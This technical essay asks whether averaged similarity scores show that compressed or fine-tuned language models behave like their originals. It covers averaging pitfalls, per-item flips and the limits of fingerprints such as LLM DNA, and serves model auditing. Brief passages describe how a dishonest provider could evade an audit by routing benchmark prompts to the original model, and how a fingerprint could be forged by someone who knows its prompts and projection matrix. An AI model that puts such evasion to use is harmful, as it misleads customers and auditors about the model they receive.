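# Does averaged representation similarity show that two models behave the same?

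## What is being averaged, and what "the same behaviour" can mean

A model similarity score is a number that summarises how alike two AI models are. To compute one, a researcher runs both models on the same inputs, records their internal activations or their answers as vectors, and reduces the comparison to a single number, usually by averaging at some step. Any such score is an *averaged similarity*. What it shows about the models' behaviour depends on what the researcher averaged, which kind of similarity they measured, and how strictly the reader defines "same behaviour".

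To cut costs, a company that sells access to a large language model might replace it with a compressed version that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and tell customers that the new version has a similarity of 0.98 to the old one. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every large language model with a broad audience has gone through this kind of compression, called quantization. Providers do advertise similarity figures. For example, Novita AI claims on a marketing page, *Comparing Kimi K2 0905 API Providers*, that its hosted copy of Kimi K2 has "96.82 % similarity" to Moonshot AI's original.

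The customer would like to conclude that the swap makes no difference. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal of compression as a "drop-in replacement" for the original. But *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers with a different statistical distribution from those of Meta's released weights. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), however, none of the three detection methods tested reliably distinguished compressed 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B from the originals.

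It is also not obvious that 0.98 is high. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) estimated a direction in the activations of a small Qwen model from 89 prompts per class, then re-estimated it in compressed copies. The cosine between the original and new directions (1 means they point the same way) was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits. A split-half check, which compared estimates from separate halves of the prompts in the uncompressed model, gave 0.9820, so 0.98 is roughly what a model scored against itself in that experiment. Even this baseline is too lenient when both models see the same prompts, because much of the sampling noise then cancels and an unchanged model should score higher.

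### Models, items and responses

A language model normally samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a model as a random map from queries to outputs. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, a model assigns a probability $P(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to an input $x$. The input, called an *item*, can be a prompt, a test question or an image. The probabilities for an item make up its *response distribution*. For comparing behaviour, a model is the rule that gives each item its response distribution.

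Sampling settings are part of that rule. Two services can run identical weights and still behave differently because their settings differ. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's Kimi team traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported to misused decoding parameters, which control how freely a model samples. Settings can also hide a difference between models. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.55 both output "yes". As Gao and colleagues point out, greedy tests check only the most likely token in each next-token distribution, while users often sample.

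A *representation* is the vector of activations that a model produces for an item at a given layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks these vectors into a matrix with one row per item, and most comparisons of models' internals start from two such matrices. The *readout* is the part of the model after that layer, which turns the representation into an output. For the last hidden layer, the readout is a single output layer.

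A *response embedding* is also a vector, but a separate, fixed text encoder produces it from the finished response. Which responses count as similar therefore depends on the encoder. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored a group of models on a scale where a high value means that responses from two models differ little more than responses from the same model. The score was 0.905 using embedding similarity but 0.341 using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, because the models were making similar points in different words. The BLEU score would matter more to a customer whose software searches the output for exact phrases.

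From representations or responses one can also build a *fingerprint*, a compact summary of a model used to identify it or trace its origin.

### Four places where averaging enters

The first average is over the tokens of a text. A model produces a vector for each token, and researchers who want one vector per text often take the mean. In an experiment with 550 variants of a Llama 2 chat model, Helm and colleagues embedded each response as the average of its per-token activations in the last layer of the base model. Speech researchers average over time in the same way. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reduced each of 500 speech samples to one vector by averaging a layer's activations over the recording. If one token's vector changes in a 200-token answer, the mean moves by 1/200 of that change, even if the token is a "not" that reverses the answer's meaning.

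Averaging can also run over repeated responses to one prompt. Ask the same question $r$ times, embed each answer with an encoder $g$, and take

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} g(y_k).$$

This mean keeps the centre of the response distribution and discards its spread. Helm and colleagues define their method with this mean but set $r = 1$ in their experiments, so each "average" was a single sampled answer. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) defines the quantity being estimated as the expected embedding for each prompt.

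Scores are also averaged over items. Accuracy is one such average, and so is the aligned cosine similarity that Klabunde and colleagues describe, which rotates one model's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible, takes the cosine for each item, and averages the results. Other scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' patterns of similarity among the same items, pool the items inside the formula and leave no per-item values to examine. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) sorted sentences into groups of 50 that shared a property such as meaning or syntax, compared models within each group, and averaged over 150 groups. A score from within such groups tests whether two models agree on fine distinctions, whereas a score over a mixed set of sentences may reflect only that both models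 separate very different inputs.

Finally, similarity can be averaged over pairs of models. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) reports the average pairwise correlation when comparing several models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compares how 15 language models explain statistics, averages word-level similarity over all model pairs within each pairing of vendors. Such an average can hide an outlier. If four models are identical and a fifth scores 0.5 against each of them, the ten pairs average 0.8, although no pair has that score.

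### Averaging first or comparing first

Suppose an encoder gives each response a single number. On two prompts, model A's responses land at +1 and −1, and model B's at −1 and +1. Average each model over the prompts and both come out at 0, a perfect match. Compare them prompt by prompt and they are 2 apart every time. For ordinary distances the rule is general:

$$\left\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (a_j - b_j) \right\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \| a_j - b_j \|,$$

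where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the two models' vectors for item $j$. The left side averages before comparing and the right side compares before averaging. Averaging first can hide a difference; it cannot create one.

Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is an everyday example of the problem. It depends on the average log-probability a model gives to the tokens of a text. Dutta and colleagues note that symmetric noise in those log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged, because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. They recommend also reporting a divergence, which measures the gap between the two models' distributions at each token and then averages those gaps.

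Many methods mix the two orders. Helm and colleagues average over repeated responses before comparing, but give each prompt its own row and compare row by row. Opposite deviations among answers to one prompt therefore cancel in their distance, but opposite shifts on two prompts do not. They acknowledge that their representations capture "mean discrepancies" and that it is unclear how to interpret their theorems for model properties that do not depend on those discrepancies.

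### Four grades of equivalence

"The two models behave the same" can be a weak claim or a very strong one. We distinguish four levels of sameness, each with an example of two models that meet it but fail the next.

1. *Equal overall score.* One model gets only the first half of a test right and another only the second half; both score 50%, yet they answer every question differently.
2. *Equal average response on each tested item.* Asked for an estimate, one model always replies 50, while another replies 0 or 100 with even odds.
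3. *Equal response distribution on each tested item.* A provider sends known benchmark prompts to the original model and everything else to a cheaper one.
4. *Equal response distribution on every possible item.* No input, under the same sampling settings, will tell the models apart.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the routing trick from the third example above among the ways a dishonest provider might evade an audit.

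Compressed models often match the original's average accuracy but not its individual answers. Dutta and colleagues found accuracy within about 2% of the original across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One 8-bit scheme left nearly every answer unchanged, so models with equal scores sometimes do give the same answers. Among small neural language models, Choshen and colleagues likewise found that two sizes of GPT-2 agreed closely on which individual sentence pairs they judged correctly. But a neural model and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, had different strengths and weaknesses despite similar average accuracy.

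Meeting one grade does not always mean meeting the grades below it. Two models with the same response distributions on the tested items also have the same average responses and expected scores on those items, but models with the same average responses can have different scores. If the correct estimate in the second example is 50, the model that always replies 50 gets full marks and the model that replies 0 or 100 gets none. Even the top grade concerns only outputs. Choshen and colleagues, who view networks as functions, accept that parameters, activation patterns and representations "can be completely different among *similar* models".

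Two real models can't be expected to behave identically, so a usable claim of sameness also needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. Which kind of sameness is needed depends on the use. Equal overall scores are enough for a leaderboard, but someone who samples long texts from a model needs the output distributions to match on their own prompts.

### From a score to a claim about behaviour

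To get from "0.98" to "drop-in replacement", the customer has to take three steps:

1. A close average means close values on each item.
2. Close representations, or close response embeddings, on an item mean close outputs on that item.
3. Close outputs on the tested items mean equivalence on the items that matter.

Each step can fail while the other two hold.

An average can hide differences on individual items when those differences cancel out, or when a few large ones are averaged with many small ones. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 quantized models on 13 bias benchmarks. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while the aggregate bias scores changed by only −1.1% to +1.6%.

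Klabunde and colleagues warn that seemingly similar representations can still yield different outputs, and *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that closer representations do not always bring closer behaviour. In *SpectrumKV*, for example, Yang (2026) compressed the vectors that three language models store for earlier tokens and use when generating text, with some of the vectors at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose by about 7,500%, while that of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B changed by less than 6%, even though Qwen's 4-bit vectors had the higher cosine similarity to their originals. Yang attributes the collapse to Qwen's attention being concentrated on a few nearby tokens, where a small error shifts a lot of weight, but only conjectures how concentrated attention must be for this to happen.

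The readout can even change while the representations stay the same. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) took models that had acquired a preference for pandas in fine-tuning and compressed only their output layer, to 3 bits. Fine-tuning had not changed that layer, and compressing it did not change the representations feeding into it. The panda preference still dropped from 53–56% to 41–42%.

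A provider who compares response distributions directly doesn't have to infer outputs from representations, but must still generalize from the tested items to the items that matter. Klabunde and colleagues note that high agreement on a test set may only mean that the inputs were easy. Ferrara found that compressed models kept refusing harmful requests and kept picking the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions, but volunteered stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their answers to open questions, as scored by another model. That rate barely changed with the level of compression, and he is unsure whether heavier compression makes a model more biased. His results are therefore better evidence about the tests than about the damage done by quantization. They show that a model can pass every short-answer check and still behave in ways those checks never sample.

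## What an average over items can and cannot guarantee about each item

The customer's first step goes from a close average to close values on each item. A few lines of algebra show when that step is safe. Write $d_i = a_i - b_i$ for the difference between the two models' vectors for item $i$. Over $n$ items, the earlier inequality between averaging first and comparing first then gains a third term:

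$$\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \right\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| d_i \| \;\le\; \max_i \| d_i \|.$$

The distance between the two models' averages is on the left, the average distance between the models is in the middle, and the largest distance on any single item is on the right.

The first inequality follows from the triangle inequality, which says that the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Dividing both sides by $n$ gives the result. The second holds because no length exceeds the largest, so the $n$ lengths add up to at most $n$ times the largest, and dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

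A small maximum distance therefore guarantees a small average distance, which in turn guarantees that the averages are close. The customer needs to reason in the opposite direction, but close averages don't guarantee a small average distance, and a small average distance doesn't guarantee a small maximum.

### Differences that cancel

Suppose model A answers "yes" to one prompt and "no" to another, while model B answers "no" and then "yes". An encoder turns "yes" into a vector $u$ and "no" into a vector $v$. Both models have the average embedding $(u+v)/2$, so the distance between their averages is zero. Yet they disagree on both prompts, and the average distance between their answers to the same prompt is $\|u-v\|$. Moving $u$ and $v$ further apart increases this average distance without limit but leaves the distance between averages at zero, so no correction factor applied to the distance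 between averages can bound how far apart the models' answers are.

Changes in correctness on individual items cancel in the same way. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) sorts items into a two-by-two table according to whether the original and the compressed model answer correctly. Let $p_{10}$ be the share that only the original gets right and $p_{01}$ the share that only the compressed model gets right. The difference in accuracy is $p_{10} - p_{01}$. The share of *flips*, items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, is $p_{10} + p_{01}$. If the models have equal accuracy, the two shares are equal but can still be large. For example, if both models score 90%, up to 20% of the items could be flips, because each model can get a different 10% wrong.

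When a compressed model has exactly the same accuracy as the original, some answers have usually still flipped between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 public evaluations of compressed models and found 145 such ties. The median share of answers that flipped in those 145 was 7.2%, and only 17 had no flips. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7B model answered 198 questions on one exam subject. Compression turned 34 answers from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the answers flipped without changing the score. According to the paper, exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on so few questions, and this case comes from a noisier part of the data.

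The net change can be far smaller than the typical change on an item. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median absolute net change in score was 0.0068. The median *item instability*, which is the average size of the change on each item regardless of direction, was 0.0678, about ten times as large. This experiment compared each model with itself under altered prompts, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing two models.

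A signed average can wrongly rank which of two compressed models is closer to the original. The tables in *Perplexity*, part of the documentation for llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed language models, report how much compression changes the probability a model gives to the correct next token. For Llama 3 8B, the mean change was −0.019 percentage points in an 8-bit version and −0.007 in a 6-bit version, which makes the 6-bit version look closer to the original. But the root mean square (RMS) change, which squares the changes before averaging so that they can't cancel, was 1.2 points at 8 bits and 2.3 at 6 bits, so the 6-bit version's probabilities had moved about twice as much.

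### Large differences among many small ones

Averaging the distances themselves prevents cancellation, but a few large differences can still disappear among many small ones. Take 1,000 prompts and suppose every embedding has length 1. Model B's embedding equals model A's on 990 prompts and points in exactly the opposite direction on the other 10. The cosine is 1 on the first group and −1 on the second, so the mean cosine is

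$$\frac{990 \times 1 + 10 \times (-1)}{1000} = 0.98.$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $\|a_i - b_i\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. This is 0 on the 990 prompts and 4 on the other 10, so the mean is $40/1000 = 0.04$.

A second pair of models could get the same score with a cosine of 0.98, or an angle of about 11 degrees, on every prompt.

| | Ten prompts reversed | Every prompt shifted a little |
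|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean squared distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mean distance | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Largest distance | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of the cosines | 0.20 | 0 |
| Prompts that differ | 10 | 1,000 |

The mean distance is even lower for the pair with ten complete reversals. The average does limit the largest distance to at most $n$ times the average, because no term in a sum of non-negative numbers can exceed the sum. With 1,000 prompts and an average of 0.02, that limit is 20, which adds no information because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

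In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested whether compression reduces accuracy evenly across image classes or mainly in a few. They trained 30 networks for each setting on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Average accuracy was 76.68% for the original networks and 76.46% both for networks with 30% of their weights removed and for networks reduced to 8-bit fixed-point numbers. Yet relative to the overall score, accuracy shifted significantly in 68 classes for the networks with weights removed and in 119 for the 8-bit networks. A test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so 68 is weak evidence of uneven damage and 119 is stronger evidence. With 90% of the weights removed, 637 classes shifted, far more than expected by chance, but average accuracy also fell to 72.60%.

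### How many items can differ

An average of squared distances does limit the number of items with large differences. Call the mean squared distance $D$, and suppose $k$ of the $n$ items have a squared distance of at least $s$. Those items contribute at least $ks$ to the total. The others contribute zero or more, so $nD \ge ks$, and therefore

$$\frac{k}{n} \le \frac{D}{s}.$$

This is Markov's inequality. In the example with ten reversed prompts, $D = 0.04$. Setting $s = 4$, the squared distance between opposite vectors, gives a limit of 1%, or 10 prompts out of 1,000. The example has exactly 10 such prompts, so no general formula based on $D$ alone could give a lower limit. For embeddings at right angles or further apart ($s = 2$), the limit is 2%, and for a cosine of 0.9 or lower ($s = 0.2$), it is 20%. At $s = 0.04$, the limit reaches 100%, so the inequality no longer rules anything out.

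The bound is often loose on real data. The 6-bit Llama 3 model's token probabilities had an RMS change of 2.295 percentage points, or a mean squared change of about 5.27. By Markov's inequality, the probability changed by 16.6 points or more for at most 1.9% of tokens. The true share was below about 0.2%, based on the percentiles llama.cpp reports.

The bound works only for averages of quantities that can't be negative. The change in accuracy on an item can be negative, so gains and losses can cancel, and a net change of zero limits the number of flips no further than the accuracy itself does. The bound also fails for the distance between two averages, because deviations on different items can cancel before the distance is computed. In the yes-and-no example that distance is zero, so using it as $D$ would wrongly imply that the models never disagree.

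Even a valid bound on how many items differ doesn't identify which ones do. The ten reversed prompts could be ten greetings or the only ten questions about drug doses in the test. It also doesn't measure how much each difference matters. A reversed embedding might correspond to a harmless change of topic in a poem, while a dose that changes from 10 mg to 100 mg might barely move the embedding.

The items that change are often not a random sample, either. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared three small language models with their 8-bit versions on 307,900 decisions. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points, although in each model between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from right to wrong and a similar number changed from wrong to right. The original and compressed versions made the same top choice in about 99% of all decisions, but in only 96.6–97.1% of those that required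 a score. Neighbouring scores often have similar probabilities, so a small shift can change which one ranks first. Merging a separately trained set of weight adjustments into the main weights, a routine step before release, also changed 0.45–0.68% of the top choices by itself.

Hooker and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. They identified images whose most common label across the 30 networks changed after weights were removed. The uncompressed networks correctly classified only 39.8% of a sample of these images, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. In a study, 85 participants judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar categories, compared with 8.9% of other images. About a fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the changes probably did no harm. The most common label also changed for 2,019 images after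 the weights were merely stored in 16 bits, nearly as many as the 2,093 after 8-bit fixed-point compression. This suggests that much of the change seen after 8-bit compression is ordinary variation between training runs.

### When an average is enough

There are three situations in which an average does tell us about every item tested.

If the average distance is exactly zero, the two models' vectors must coincide on every item, because non-negative numbers can only average to zero if each of them is zero. A mean cosine of exactly 1 means that every pair of vectors points the same way, though their lengths may differ. Neither guarantee holds for rounded values. If 2 of 1,000 prompts have completely reversed vectors and the rest point the same way, the mean cosine is 0.996, which rounds to 1.00 at two decimals. For models that sample their answers, a match on one response per prompt also doesn't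 show that the rest of their response distributions match.

If every tested item has been checked and the largest distance is small, such as 0.05, then the two models' representations of each tested item are close, whatever the average. The largest distance the scale allows, such as 2 for vectors of length 1, doesn't help because every pair of vectors falls within it. A mean and a maximum together also show how widespread the differences are. If the mean squared distance is 0.04 and the largest squared distance is 0.05, at least 80% of the items must differ, because fewer could not produce that mean even if they all differed by the maximum.

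An average describes individual items well when the differences are spread evenly across them. The standard deviation of the per-item scores can be used to check this. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of values at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean to $1/k^2$. If the mean cosine is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.005, a cosine of 0.96 is four standard deviations below the mean, so at most 1 item in 16 can be that low. In the example with ten reversed prompts, the standard deviation is 0.20, forty times as large. Since no cosine can exceed 1, a spread this large around a mean of 0.98 must come from a few very low values.

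Averages can also be informative in practice where the mathematics guarantees nothing. Choshen and colleagues tested language models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. When the two sizes of GPT-2 that agreed on individual sentence pairs had similar average performance, their accuracies across the 67 contrasts correlated above 0.9, apparently because such models learn grammar in much the same order. Choshen and colleagues also imagined two models that agree on everything but nouns, one producing only feminine nouns and the other only plural ones. These could have the same average accuracy while failing on different contrasts. A simple model that looked only at word frequency did show a different pattern from GPT-2, getting 7 of the contrasts completely right and 8 completely wrong. How much we can infer from a shared average therefore depends on what else the models have in common, which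 we can't learn from the average itself.

### How weights change the score

A plain mean gives each prompt equal weight, and that is a choice. More generally, a weighted score multiplies each item's value by a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. In the example with ten reversed prompts, let $W$ be the total weight of those ten. The weighted mean cosine is

$$(1 - W)\times 1 + W \times (-1) = 1 - 2W.$$

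The same two models get different scores depending on how the prompts are weighted. Equal weights give $W = 0.01$ and a score of 0.98. If the ten prompts make up 30% of a customer's traffic, weighting by traffic gives $W = 0.3$ and a score of 0.4. If the tester leaves them out, $W = 0$ and the score is a perfect 1.

Weighting by subject has similar effects. Suppose the ten reversals all occur among 50 medical prompts. The mean cosine is then 0.6 on the medical prompts and 1 on the other 950, so an average that counts the two groups equally is 0.8. Weighting subjects equally can reveal a small group's failures, but it also magnifies the group's noise. In *Chinese Decision*, one model's macro accuracy, which averages over domains, rose by 0.15 points after compression. The whole gain came from 28 more correct answers out of 4,300 legal decisions. Those 28 answers would add less than 0.01 points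 to accuracy over all 307,900 decisions.

The same issue affects theorems about similarity. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, define the distance between two language models $f_1$ and $f_2$ as

$$d_H(f_1, f_2) = \sqrt{\sum_{x} \mu(x)\, \| f_1(x) - f_2(x) \|^2},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the weight of prompt $x$. They prove that two models whose fingerprints are close enough are also close in this distance, a property they call "genetic determinism". The result limits a weighted average and so leaves room for large differences on single prompts. No term in the sum can exceed the total, which gives a limit for each prompt:

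$$\| f_1(x) - f_2(x) \| \le \frac{d_H(f_1, f_2)}{\sqrt{\mu(x)}}.$$

With 10,000 equally weighted prompts, the difference on one prompt can be 100 times the overall distance. Wu and colleagues define the distance over all possible texts up to some maximum length, so a typical prompt has a tiny weight, and the overall distance only weakly limits the difference on that prompt. If a prompt had zero weight, two models could differ by any amount on that prompt alone and still be at distance zero, which is why the proof requires every weight to be positive.

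### What to report alongside the mean

Most of these problems are easy to fix. Anyone who has averaged per-item distances already has the individual values, and can publish quantiles, the maximum and subgroup scores next to the mean.

For the 6-bit Llama 3 model, the mean change in the correct token's probability was −0.007 percentage points, and the median was zero. Yet one token in a hundred lost at least 6.8 percentage points, one in a thousand lost at least 16.6, and the worst lost 68.5. The mean alone doesn't show that these large losses occurred.

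The quantiles need to go far enough into the tail. In the example with ten reversed prompts, the median and the 95th percentile of the distances are both zero. A Hugging Face post, *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a compressed model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. A 44 GB version had a lower mean than a 41.66 GB version (0.217 against 0.244), and also a lower median and 99th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, the larger version was worse, at 11.7 against 5.0. These are one user's measurements, but the difference could matter to someone who generates long texts, since a 1,000-token answer would on average include one token from that last 0.1%.

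The maximum covers every tested item, but it depends on a single value and tends to grow as the test gets longer. In the Llama 4 comparison it was 24.2 for the larger file and 25.8 for the smaller, which didn't reveal the gap at the 99.9th percentile. A compromise is to average over the worst few items. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes one such measure, *worst-tail degradation*, which averages over a share of the items fixed in advance, such as the worst tenth. In the example with ten reversed prompts, the squared distance averages 0.4 over the worst tenth and 4 over the worst hundredth, compared with 0.04 overall.

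Quantiles show how large the worst differences are, and subgroup scores help to locate them. *GHOST-Q* (2026) tested six compressed models that answer questions about images. Five stayed within 2 percentage points of their originals on a general benchmark, MMStar. But one of those five, the 4-bit version of Idefics3, lost 1.24 points on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a picture. On that test, 257 answers went from right to wrong and 145 from wrong to right. The same model gained 1.22 points on another task, A-exist. Both changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, yet they average to almost zero. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when compression changed a bias score significantly, it was as likely to increase the bias as to reduce it. On one dataset, FMT10K, the significant changes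 ranged from −3.9 to +3.1 standard deviations.

Subgroup scores are unreliable when the subgroup has too few items. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) examined a benchmark whose rarest class contained two examples. Accuracy on that class could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one changed answer moved the "worst-class accuracy" by 0.5. The paper could not distinguish the resulting scores from sampling noise. A worst-group score is therefore hard to interpret unless the group's size is reported with it.

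## Fingerprints built from model responses

Developers sometimes release a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model as their own. To trace such copies, researchers condense a model's answers to many prompts into a fingerprint, which may be a short vector or a point on a map, and check how close two fingerprints are. Since the fingerprint comes from what a model writes, a close match can look like evidence that two models behave the same, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the method averages.

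### The data kernel perspective space

Helm and colleagues compared their 550 Llama 2 variants with a method called the data kernel perspective space. It places a collection of models on a map in four steps:

1. Put the same $m$ prompts to every model and collect $r$ responses to each prompt.
2. Embed each response with a fixed text encoder and average the $r$ vectors for each prompt. Each model now has a table with one row per prompt.
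3. Compute the distance between every pair of tables.
4. Use multidimensional scaling to find a point for each model, so that distances between points match distances between tables as closely as possible.

For two models with average embeddings $\bar a_j$ and $\bar b_j$ on prompt $j$, *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* defines the distance in step 3 as

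$$D(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \|\bar a_j - \bar b_j\|^2}.$$

Earlier papers divide by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$. For a fixed set of prompts, this scales every distance by the same factor and leaves the shape of the map unchanged.

Multidimensional scaling computes positions from distances. Given three models at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other, it puts them at the corners of a right-angled triangle. The classical version squares the distances, centres the resulting matrix to turn it into inner products, and takes the coordinates from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An exact map of hundreds of models could need hundreds of dimensions, so researchers keep only a few. Dropping dimensions can reduce the distances between points but not increase them, so two models may appear close together on the map even when their tables differ.

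The averaging in step 2 makes the result depend on $r$. Let $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ be the two models' expected embeddings on a prompt, and let $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ measure how much single responses vary around them. If the responses are independent, the expected squared distance between the averages is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar a - \bar b\|^2 = \|\mu_a - \mu_b\|^2 + \frac{\gamma_a + \gamma_b}{r}.$$

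The second term is sampling noise. In the earlier example, one model always replies 50 and another replies 0 or 100 with even odds. If the encoder returns the number itself and each prompt gets one response, the two models are always 50 apart. Two identical copies of the second model are either 0 or 100 apart, with a root mean square distance of about 71, so they look further apart than the two different models.

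More responses remove the noise, but they also remove the difference in spread. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that the map approaches the one built from expected embeddings, provided the average variance of the responses divided by $r$ shrinks to zero. In the example, both distances then fall to zero, and the model that always replies 50 becomes indistinguishable from the one that never does. So even with unlimited data, the method can establish only the second grade of equivalence, which is equal average responses as measured by the encoder.

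### LLM DNA

Wu and colleagues' fingerprint, LLM DNA, can be computed for one model without comparing it to others. They give the model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks, and sample one response to each. They embed each response with a text encoder and join the 600 embeddings end to end into one vector. If each embedding has 4,096 entries, the joined vector has about 2.5 million. They then multiply it by a matrix of random numbers, the same one for every model, to shrink it to 128 entries.

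Before that last step, the squared distance between two models' long vectors is the sum of their squared distances on each prompt:

$$\|E_A - E_B\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \|a_j - b_j\|^2.$$

This is $m$ times the squared distance in the data kernel perspective space. With the same encoder and one response per prompt, the two methods measure the same quantity up to a constant factor and differ only in how they compress it. Both keep the prompts separate until they compute the distance, so opposite shifts on two prompts add to the total instead of cancelling.

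Each of the 128 entries in the random projection is a random weighted sum over the whole long vector, so the fingerprint no longer records which prompts the models answered differently. The projection still roughly preserves distances. With Gaussian weights scaled so that squared lengths are right on average, the typical error with 128 entries is about 12% in a squared distance, or 6% in the distance itself.

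### What the theorem behind LLM DNA guarantees

Besides genetic determinism (close fingerprints mean close outputs on average), Wu and colleagues claim a second property, *inheritance*: a model derived from another by a small change has a similar fingerprint. Both follow from a two-sided bound:

$$c_1\, d_H(f_1, f_2) \;\le\; d_\tau(f_1, f_2) \;\le\; c_2\, d_H(f_1, f_2).$$

Here $d_\tau$ is the distance between the fingerprints, $d_H$ is the weighted distance between the models' outputs from the previous section, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. If $d_H$ is below $\epsilon/c_2$, the right-hand inequality implies that the fingerprints are within $\epsilon$ of each other, so inheritance holds. If $d_\tau$ is below $c_1\epsilon$, the left-hand inequality implies that the models' outputs are within $\epsilon$ of each other, so genetic determinism holds.

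Wu and colleagues define the "evolution" of a model as a change that moves its outputs by less than a set distance, and count fine-tuning and distillation as examples. Their inheritance theorem shows that small changes in output lead to small changes in the fingerprint, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is a small change. That depends on the model and the training data.

Genetic determinism is limited, as already described, because $d_H^2$ is an average over inputs. If $c_1 = 0.9$ and two fingerprints are 0.09 apart, then $d_H$ is at most 0.1 and the mean squared difference is at most 0.01. If the outputs are embeddings of length 1, the Markov bound still allows one input in 400 (by weight) to have opposite embeddings from the two models.

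The proof that such a fingerprint exists covers a finite set of $K$ models. It uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that a finite set of points in a space with very many dimensions can be squeezed into far fewer with little distortion of the distances between them. The number of entries required grows as

$$L = O\!\left(\left[\frac{c_2 + c_1}{c_2 - c_1}\right]^2 \log K\right).$$

Squaring the number of models only doubles the length of the fingerprint. The fingerprint also gets longer as $c_1$ and $c_2$ get closer together. A random projection achieves the bound with probability at least $1 - 2/K^2$.

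No such projection can distinguish every pair of models. A linear map from 2.5 million numbers to 128 sends many non-zero differences to zero, so two models separated by one of these would get identical fingerprints. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, but someone who knew the prompts and the matrix could try to cause it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't robust to deliberate attacks, although they describe the reverse case, in which a thief trains a copied model to have a very different fingerprint.

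The procedure also differs from the theorem in what it uses as a model's output. In the theorem, the output is a list of scores for every possible response, which in effect contains the model's whole response distribution. The procedure uses the embedding of one sampled response instead. Wu and colleagues intend distances between embeddings to stand in for distances between the scores, but their proof doesn't cover this substitution.

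It also doesn't remove the error from using a sample of prompts. Their concentration bound implies that with 600 independent prompts and embeddings of length 1, the measured mean squared distance is within 0.25 of the true value with about 98% probability. That margin is wide for confirming a mean cosine of 0.98, which corresponds to a mean squared distance of 0.04.

### How well LLM DNA finds related models

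Wu and colleagues fingerprinted 305 models from 153 organisations. They took 83 related pairs from the family relationships listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and drew another 83 pairs at random to serve as unrelated ones. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five random seeds.

The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen related pair above a randomly chosen unrelated one, reached 0.992, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guessing that models from the same organisation are related gave an AUC of 0.606. Each test set had only about 33 pairs. The comparison was also fairly easy, because two models drawn at random from 305 are usually very different. Among models that share the Qwen2 tokenizer, which are harder to tell apart, the AUC fell to between 0.926 and 0.960, depending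 on the encoder.

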